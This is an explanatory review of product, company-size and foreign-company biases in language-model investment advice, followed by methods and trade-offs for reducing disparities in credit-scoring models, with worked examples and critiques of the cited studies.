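*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models keep recommending the same investments. The researchers wrote 16,200 prompts that varied details such as budget, investment period and risk tolerance, and put each prompt to seven models five times. The models named stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies, savings products or mixed portfolios.

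They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is zero if every product receives the same amount and approaches 1 if one product among many receives nearly everything. With n products in order from the smallest amount x₁ to the largest xₙ, the formula is

Gini = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σxᵢ)

If a model recommends four stocks 1, 1, 2 and 16 times, the numerator is −3 − 1 + 2 + 48 = 46 and the denominator is 4 × 20 = 80, so the index is 0.58.

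The index, calculated from the amount of money recommended, averaged 0.95 for stocks, 0.94 for savings products and 0.93 for both mutual funds and cryptocurrencies across the seven models. For stocks, it ranged from 0.91 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.98 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The models consistently favoured Apple and Microsoft, and prompts designed to reduce the bias did not remove it.

These values show strong concentration, but not how much of it is a mistake. An index fund that holds companies in proportion to their market value would also have a high Gini index, because a few companies are worth far more than the rest. The measure also ignores products that a model never mentions, so a model that always split the money equally between the same two stocks would score zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 2,961 different stocks and Gemini 1.5 Flash only 278, but their Gini values were similar, at 0.91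 and 0.94.

An auditor should compare the recommendations with a benchmark, such as a broad market index, and look at individual clients' portfolios as well as all clients' portfolios combined. If a client puts half her savings into one company and its shares fall by half, she loses a quarter of her savings. If the company instead makes up 6% of a diversified fund she holds, the same fall costs her 3% of her money in the fund. Concentrating on one mutual fund may be good advice if that fund is cheap and diversified.

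### Larger companies

In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour certain companies when the evidence is balanced. They chose 427 stocks that had stayed in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, for five years. For each stock, a model read equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling, all predicting a price move of 5%, and had to choose whether to buy or sell. The researchers repeated this ten times per stock in random order.

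The preference score is the absolute difference between the numbers of buy and sell answers, divided by ten. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring quarters was significant in four of the six models, but not in GPT-4.1 or Mistral-24B. In Llama 4 Scout, one of the four, the second-largest quarter scored highest and the third-largest scored lowest, so scores do not always rise with company size.

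Lee and colleagues interpret this as a preference for large companies in most models. But their score counts ten sell answers the same as ten buy answers, so it shows only that the models gave more one-sided answers about larger companies, not that they recommended buying them more often. A model that chose at random would score about 0.25 on average instead of zero. Every company was in the S&P 500, so the smallest quarter contained no truly small firms.

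*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, a position paper by Kong, Lee and colleagues (February 2026), offers an explanation for the one-sided answers: training text may contain more about large, well-known companies that survived than about those that failed. Kong and colleagues cite another study in which models were more confident about larger firms, which fits this pattern. They also warn against tests that leave out failed companies. The 427-stock sample has this weakness, since every company in it had stayed in the index for five years. Of the 164 papers on language models in finance that Kong and colleagues reviewed, only 1.2% discussed this problem.

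The position paper strengthens the explanation but is not a replication on newer models. The product and company-size studies used models from 2023 to 2025, so a firm should repeat the tests on its own model. The firm should record buy and sell answers separately and include small companies and companies that later failed.

### Foreign companies

The evidence on foreign companies is stronger, because researchers compared forecasts with actual results and tested the likely cause. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked the American model ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to predict share prices and earnings per share for 31 December 2024 for 4,978 companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. Both models' training data ended in mid-2024.

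ChatGPT's price forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, a gap of about 12.5% of the average actual price. Its forecasts of earnings per share were 0.40 yuan higher, or 68% of the actual average. Its average error was also larger than DeepSeek's, by about 12% for prices and 68% for earnings. All the forecasts share one target date, so these error sizes may not hold in other periods.

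Missing news appears to be the cause. The average company in the sample had about 27 articles in the Chinese media database and fewer than two in the American one, and the American coverage missed negative news in particular. When Cao and colleagues gave both models summaries of Chinese news about each company, the difference between their forecasts became statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models also agreed closely about US companies and about invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, so it is unlikely that ChatGPT was simply reacting to a Chinese name.

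ChatGPT was more pessimistic than DeepSeek about a foreign company when the American media had missed mainly good news about it, so an investor cannot correct the forecasts by subtracting a fixed amount. Too much optimism can lead investors to overpay, and a sound company can find it harder to raise money if forecasts are too pessimistic. A firm that uses a language model to rank foreign companies should give it local-language news about each one, then check the forecast errors separately for each country.

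## Reducing disparities and deciding what cost to accept

When an audit finds a disparity that a firm cannot justify, someone has to choose a remedy and decide how much accuracy or profit to give up for it. A firm can re-rank a list of startups or rewrite a language model's instructions, but most research on remedies concerns models that score loan applicants. Pre-processing remedies change the training data, in-processing remedies change how the model learns, and post-processing remedies change finished scores or decisions. Lenders often try simpler steps first, such as correcting the target variable, removing inputs or comparing several ordinary models.

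### Changing the target or the data

If a lender's target variable undervalues one group's loans, the lender should change the target first. Otherwise, every later remedy would correct predictions of the wrong outcome. If the problem is thin credit files, the lender needs more data on each applicant.

These changes apply equally to everyone, so they carry little risk of disparate treatment. The lender needs group data only to check whether the gap has narrowed. The changes mostly take time and money. A model that predicts three-year profit can learn only from loans at least three years old, made when the economy and the applicants may have been different. Better data can widen access, as Blattner and Nelson's simulation suggested, but new inputs may be proxies, so the lender has to repeat the audit after adding them.

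### Removing inputs one at a time

In drop-one analysis, the lender removes one input, retrains the model and compares the result with the original. Suppose the original model's adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.70 and its AUC, which measures how well it ranks applicants by risk, is 0.780. Removing the applicant's type of telephone raises the AIR to 0.74 and lowers the AUC only to 0.779, so the lender drops that input. Removing income raises the AIR to 0.76 but lowers the AUC to 0.741, so the lender keeps income.

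The lender uses group data only for testing, so the risk of disparate treatment is low. But removing one input at a time works badly when inputs overlap. If postcode and telephone area code both reveal an applicant's group, removing either one changes little because the model relies on the other. Testing every pair of inputs in a model with 1,000 of them would require training 499,500 models.

Drop-one analysis is still common. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who work on fair lending in the United States, and most named drop-one analysis as their main remedy. One engineer called it an "old school method" that no longer works.

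### Searching many models

Because training is partly random, two models can be equally accurate overall but approve different people. A lender can use this to look for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) by training many models, discarding those that are not accurate enough and choosing the one with the smallest disparity between groups. The lender needs data on which group each person belongs to in order to compare the finished models, but the models never use that data.

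Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained thousands of models with each of three standard methods on public data about incomes, employment and New York mortgages. The gap in favourable decisions between White people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points across models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 points. The main exception was one method on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap might reduce accuracy by about 5%.

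The researchers trained each model on a sample of no more than 3,000 people. A lender with a million records would probably see less variation between models and so gain less from retraining. Each of its models would also cost far more than the $0.00004 the researchers estimated for theirs.

Hays and colleagues propose a rule for when a lender should stop retraining its model to reduce a disparity. The lender compares the cost of training one more model with the value it places on narrowing the gap. If a model costs $500 in computing and staff time, and the lender would pay $5,000 to narrow the gap by one percentage point, it should stop once another model would narrow the gap by less than 0.1 points on average.

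That average gain is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the typical improvement if it does. The chance falls as the search goes on. After 60 random attempts, the probability that the 61st is the best yet is only 1 in 61. The lender does not know how large an improvement would be, but it cannot exceed the current gap. Hays and colleagues use this to prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, the expected gain is at most

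u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

where u is the smallest gap found so far and t is the number of models trained. With a gap of 10 points and 95% confidence, this limit falls to 0.1 points after about 985 models.

The limit is cautious. In the experiments, the actual expected gain fell to a few hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in some cases after fewer than 10. The rule covers only random retraining, so a lender that stops retraining may still find a better model by changing the inputs or the target.

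### Reweighting or repairing the training data

Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others during training. Each case gets the weight

P(G) × P(Y) / P(G, Y)

where G is the borrower's group and Y is whether they repaid. Suppose 800 of 1,000 past borrowers in group A repaid, and 700 of 1,000 in group B. The overall repayment rate is 75%, so each group "should" contain 750 good payers. The lender gives B's good payers a weight of 750/700, or 1.07, and B's defaulters 250/300, or 0.83. A's good payers get 0.94 and A's defaulters 1.25. Both groups then have a repayment rate of 75% in the weighted data, so an input that reveals only a person's group no longer helps to predict repayment.

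The lender needs group data to train the model but not to score new applicants. The main drawback is worse calibration. If the groups really do differ in repayment, the new model will tend to underestimate risk in group B and overestimate it in group A.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) had the more radical aim of repairing a dataset so that no model trained on it could produce a disparate impact. Its method changes input values while keeping people in the same order within their group. For example, incomes of $30,000, $50,000 and $70,000 in group A and $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000 in group B might become $25,000, $40,000 and $55,000 in both. Income then no longer reveals the group, but the model also loses information about who can afford the loan. The lender would also have to use each new applicant's group to convert their income, which would generally be disparate treatment.

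Chhun and colleagues suggest pre-processing for a firm that trains several models on the same data, such as one for approvals and one for prices, because the firm can correct the data once for all of them.

### Changing how the model learns

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. A fairness penalty adds the disparity to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + λ × approval gap

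Suppose one model has an error of 0.200 and an approval gap of 0.18, and another has an error of 0.205 and a gap of 0.10. Training that minimizes error alone selects the first model. If training minimizes error plus λ times the gap, with λ set at 0.1, the totals are 0.218 and 0.215, so it selects the second. The lender's choice of λ determines how much accuracy it will give up to reduce the gap.

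Adversarial training uses a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions or internal calculations. The first model is trained to predict repayment well while making the second model's predictions of group inaccurate. Both methods need group data during training but not for new applicants.

In-processing may offer the best balance between accuracy and fairness, according to Chhun and colleagues, because training optimises both at once. But it requires full access to the data and the training procedure, so a bank that has bought a finished model from a supplier cannot use this method. Many in-processing techniques also work only with certain types of model.

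### Adjusting scores or cut-offs

A lender can use post-processing on a model it bought, as long as it can see the model's scores. One such method, reject-option adjustment, changes decisions only for applicants close to the cut-off. Suppose the lender normally refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 5%. For applicants between 4% and 6%, it could instead approve everyone in the disadvantaged group (group B) and refuse everyone else. An applicant from group B with a 5.5% risk would then get a loan, while one from group A with a 4.5% risk would not.

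The lender needs to know each applicant's group when deciding, which makes the risk of disparate treatment very high. Adding race and gender to a risk model to correct its estimates, as Coots and colleagues did in their simulation, has the same problem. Moving a single cut-off for everyone avoids this problem, but the effect on the disparity depends on how scores are distributed.

| Remedy | Where the lender uses group data | Main cost | Risk of disparate treatment in the US |
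|---|---|---|---|
| New target or data | Testing | Time and data purchases | Low |
| Removing inputs | Testing | Lost information; overlapping proxies remain | Low |
| Searching many models | Comparing finished models | Computing, staff time and some accuracy | Usually low |
| Reweighting | Training | Calibration | Disputed |
| Repairing inputs | Training and each decision | Lost information | High |
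| Penalty or adversary | Training | Accuracy and added complexity | Disputed |
| Group-specific scores or cut-offs | Each decision | Different rules for equal risks | High |

The disputed cases depend on whether using group data in training counts as deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic. Many lenders fear it does. Black and colleagues disagree, but lenders have little reason to be the first to test this in court.

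### What the corrections cost in experiments

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, the July 2026 study of 20,000 loan applications, tested three methods. Reweighting, the pre-processing method, raised a logistic regression's AIR from 0.67 to 0.85 and lowered its AUC from 0.734 to 0.723. With adversarial training, the in-processing method, a model made of decision trees had an AIR of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765. Reject-option adjustment, the post-processing method, raised a neural network's AIR from 0.58 to 0.81. The paper concludes that improving fairness reduces accuracy less than people assume.

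However, these figures cannot all be right. For the original logistic regression, an AIR of 0.67 and the reported approval gap of 5.7 percentage points imply approval rates of about 12% and 17%. Only 15% of the borrowers defaulted, so a model that refused more than four-fifths of applicants could not have reached the 78.5% accuracy that the paper reports. The paper may have divided refusal rates instead of approval rates. Approval rates would then be about 88% and 83%, and the original AIR would be 0.94, which is much less worrying. The paper also lists a coefficient for group membership, although it says the model did not use it. The small loss of accuracy is plausible, but this study is weak evidence for it.

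Giang and colleagues tested six corrections for differences between men and women on five public credit datasets. AdaFair, an in-processing method, often predicted best. On a set of credit card applications, its balanced accuracy was 0.86, compared with 0.76 for the best ordinary model. But its approval rates for men and women differed by 10 percentage points, versus 8 for the ordinary model.

A correction can also make disparities worse for new applicants. In the same applications, Giang and colleagues adjusted one model's decisions to equalise its error rates between men and women. On a test set of only about 200 people, the two gaps in error rates added up to 6 points before the adjustment and 20 after. On 9,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, the same method reduced a neural network's combined gap from 8.8 to 1.4 points, with almost no loss of accuracy. Each result comes from a single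 split of the data into training and test sets, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Choosing among less discriminatory models

Suppose a search produces three candidate models, X, Y and Z, to replace a lender's current one. The lender has 8,000 applicants in group A and 2,000 in group B, and approves 60% of group A under every model. The profit figures are assumptions because AUC alone does not determine profit.

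| Model | AUC | Loss of AUC | AIR | Approved in B | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.780 | – | 0.70 | 840 | $10.00 million |
| X | 0.778 | 0.26% | 0.79 | 948 | $9.97 million |
| Y | 0.772 | 1.03% | 0.84 | 1,008 | $9.90 million |
| Z | 0.755 | 3.21% | 0.91 | 1,092 | $9.60 million |

If the lender accepts a 1% relative loss of AUC, the minimum AUC is 0.7722. Candidate Y falls short by 0.0002, so the lender chooses X. With a 2% tolerance, the minimum is 0.7644 and the lender chooses Y. This small change in the tolerance results in loans for 60 more people in group B.

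*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports three other rules that lenders use. Some accept a loss of one to two percentage points. Others accept any model within the current model's confidence interval, or any that outperforms an earlier version of the lender's own system. The paper also discusses requiring a fixed reduction in disparity for each point of accuracy lost. If the lender always picks the acceptable model with the highest AIR, the choice depends almost entirely on the rule:

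| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| No loss of AUC | Current model |
| At most 1% below the current AUC | X |
| At most 2% below the current AUC | Y |
| At most one percentage point below | Y |
| Within a confidence interval of 0.770 to 0.790 | Y |
| Better than an earlier model with an AUC of 0.750 | Z |
| Approval gap narrows by two points per point of AUC lost | Z |

"One percent" and "one percentage point" lead to different models here, so a policy has to specify which one applies. The confidence-interval rule perversely lets a lender accept a less accurate model if it tests on fewer people, because the smaller sample widens the interval.

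Money is a better basis for the decision than AUC, which averages over the whole range of scores, including those of applicants the lender would never approve. In this example, switching from the current model to X costs about $280 for each additional approval in group B. Going from X to Y costs about $1,170 for each further approval, and going from Y to Z costs about $3,570. These figures support choosing Y over X if the lender is willing to pay about $1,170 per further approval to widen access. Z needs a stronger justification because each further approval costs about three times as much.

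### Testing the winner on fresh data

When a lender chooses the model with the highest estimated AIR from many candidates, that estimate is usually too high. Suppose 100 models all have a true AIR of 0.75, but sampling error shifts each estimate by about 0.02. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will be about 0.80 on average. The lender therefore needs to test the chosen model on people whose data it did not use to train the models or choose between them.

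*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) ran repeated searches for the model with the smallest disparity among 100 candidates, then compared all 100 on separate data. On a large income dataset, the chosen model still had the smallest disparity in 30% to 73% of searches, depending on the method. On 1,000 German loans, it did so in less than 2%, hardly better than the 1% expected from choosing at random.

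For the income data, the search still reduced disparities on the separate data by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, and some of the selected models also predicted better than the average candidate. The search produced no significant improvement on the German loans.

If a fresh sample of 10,000 applicants produced the example's approval rates, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.80 to 0.88 for Y's AIR and about 0.75 to 0.83 for X's. The lender should compare the candidate and the current model on the same applicants, preferably from a later period. If the candidate fails, the lender cannot simply test the runner-up on the same sample, because it would then be using that sample to select a model as well as to test it.

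This problem is harder for courts because, as Laufer and colleagues point out, someone suing a lender can build a rule that fits the existing records perfectly but would fail on new applicants. They propose that an alternative should count only if a court can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate in future and significantly less discriminatory. That standard is stricter about accuracy than either tolerance in the example and would probably exclude Y.

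### How far a search can go in theory

No known method can efficiently find the least discriminatory model in every case. Laufer and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a less discriminatory model exists is NP-complete, which means that all known methods can take impractically long as the data grow. But they proved that a lender with full knowledge of its applicants could efficiently get as close to the minimum disparity as it liked. A lender therefore has little excuse for missing a large improvement just because the best model is hard to find.

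Another of their results concerns lenders who say that different repayment rates make a disparity unavoidable. They measure a model's usefulness as its true positive rate (TPR) minus its false positive rate (FPR), with the FPR multiplied by a weight for the cost of defaults. Below a certain level of usefulness, some rule with equal approval rates is always at least as useful. Take the invented lender from the discussion of fairness measures, whose good payers make up 80% of A and 70% of B. With a weight of 1, the threshold is

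1 − min(1,000/1,500, 1,000/500) × (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.93

The two fractions are A's size divided by the number of good payers, and B's size divided by the number of defaulters. The lender's own model scores only 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, so different repayment rates alone do not explain its disparity.

The theorem shows that a better rule exists, but the lender may be unable to find it. It knows only whether an applicant is in the high or low score band, and with that information equal approval rates cost it $12,500. To do better, it would need data that separate good payers from defaulters within each band. When a search stops producing improvements, new data may help more than further retraining.

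### How US lenders search in practice

Black and colleagues spoke to engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations. All the participants at regulated lenders said their organisation had a designated fair-lending team. Lenders typically test a model more thoroughly the more directly it affects customers. They also review its inputs, often sorting them into red (forbidden), yellow (needs examination) and green (easily defended) lists.

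Lenders varied widely in how hard they looked for fairer alternatives. A few built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the original's. At the other extreme, one bank's lawyer said the bank often did not test models that used only ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify them.

Lenders almost always decide case by case how much model performance they will give up to reduce a disparity. According to a former regulator, several companies accepted no loss. One vendor described modellers who compared models on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how well scores separate defaulters from everyone else, and rejected an alternative because it scored 0.49 and the current model scored 0.50. The vendor noted that lenders let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and asked why they would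 not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

Many lenders also keep group data away from the people who build models, so that race or sex doesn't influence the design, and have a separate team run the fairness tests. One engineer described being told to change a model without being allowed to see the results that showed what was wrong. Some firms now let a single team build the best model it can, freeze it and only then test for disparities. Another firm gives modellers a tool that reports a rough measure of bias, but limits how often they can use it so that they cannot work out applicants' race by trial and error.

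The main motive for this work was regulatory supervision. Participants worried more about routine fair-lending examinations than about lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk their firm "wouldn't even do this review." Lenders concentrated on race and sex, partly because examiners seemed satisfied with that, although the law also protects other characteristics.

The sample leaves out small lenders and state regulators, and participants may have described their employers too favourably. The interviews also took place before federal credit rules stopped recognising disparate impact. If examinations were the main reason for searching, some lenders will probably search less now, even though state law and the Fair Housing Act can still require them to justify a disparity.

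### The case against large corrections

Lenders' first objection is that a less accurate model loses money. It approves more people who default or rejects more who would repay, and a competitor with a better model can take the most profitable customers. One bank lawyer told Black and colleagues, "I don't think we have to make unprofitable decisions." In the Upstart review, the alternative that closed more of the approval gap also reduced lenders' and investors' expected profit much more.

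Chhun and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether the conflict between accuracy and fairness is inevitable. Some of the conflict follows from real differences in risk, but some comes from poor data or design choices that a lender can improve. Comparing the loss of accuracy with a model's ordinary deterioration is a good but incomplete reply to lenders that refuse any loss. Retraining ends the deterioration, while a less accurate replacement may cost money for years. A lender should therefore estimate how much money the lower accuracy would cost over the model's expected life. The experiments on reweighting, penalties and adjusted decisions cannot provide that estimate because they report accuracy, not credit losses.

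A correction can also hurt the people it is meant to help. When the hypothetical lender equalised approval rates, half of the additional borrowers in group B would have defaulted. The best solution is to use better data or a better model to find applicants who will repay, instead of simply approving riskier ones. If a correction still leads to more defaults, the lender can offer smaller loans, and it should report the additional defaults alongside the additional approvals.

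The objection to unequal rules is strongest against group-specific cut-offs, which lead to different decisions for people with the same risk. It is much weaker against searching for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, since the chosen model applies the same formula to everyone. Critics can still object that the lender chose the formula partly for its effect on racial groups. But lenders already choose between formulas for many reasons, and rejecting an equally accurate formula with a smaller disparity also affects those groups.

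These arguments support modest corrections more clearly than large ones. A lender has little excuse for rejecting candidate X if its results hold on new data, and Y is reasonable at the assumed cost. Choosing Z would require evidence that the additional borrowers benefit and that the lender can bear the loss.

### What to record, monitor and re-test

Before the search, the lender should write down its main fairness measure, its tolerance and when it will stop. During the search, it should record the settings, accuracy and disparities of every candidate, including those it rejects. This log should not be used as evidence against a lender merely because a rejected model later turns out to be fairer than the chosen one. Laufer and colleagues' experiments show that this can easily happen in an honest search.

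Black and colleagues describe the memo that lenders often prepare for regulators when they want to use a model with a disparate impact. It covers the model, its inputs, its performance and the test results, and explains why the lender did not adopt any viable alternative. A lender can end up using the memo to defend a decision it has already made. Recording and dating the tolerance before anyone sees the candidate models makes this harder.

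Correcting one disparity can create another. Chhun and colleagues warn that a strong correction for sex may worsen differences by age, so before and after launch the lender should check every characteristic for which it has data. They also recommend continuous monitoring by group, with warnings and periodic reviews. The lender should track approvals, prices, calibration and decisions that staff override. As loans mature, it should check whether the additional borrowers repay as often as it expected, to measure the correction's actual cost.

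If the AIR falls from 0.84 to 0.78 in the months after launch, the lender can look for the cause by running the current model on last year's applicants. If their AIR is still 0.84, the model has not changed and the likely cause is a different mix of applicants, perhaps because of a new advertising campaign. If their AIR has also fallen, someone has probably changed the model or the cut-off. The lender should retest after any change to the model, cut-off, data supplier or marketing, rather than wait for the next scheduled review.

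### Who should decide

At the lenders in the interviews, the business side usually made the final decision. The fair-lending team advised, but an executive could decide that an alternative was not worth its cost and accept the legal risk. The decision is therefore made by the people whose results would suffer most from a correction, and the applicants who bear the disparity have no part in it.

Chhun and colleagues argue that firms should not leave the decision to data scientists. They suggest that the board approve a written fairness policy and receive regular reports, and that business units adapt the policy to each product. Technical staff would choose the methods, independent validators would check the results, and internal auditors would check that the process works. Most banks already use a similar structure to manage other model risks.

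The board should also set the tolerance, preferably as an amount of money, before the search begins. An executive who wants to reject an alternative within that tolerance should have to give written reasons to someone who is not responsible for the product's profits.
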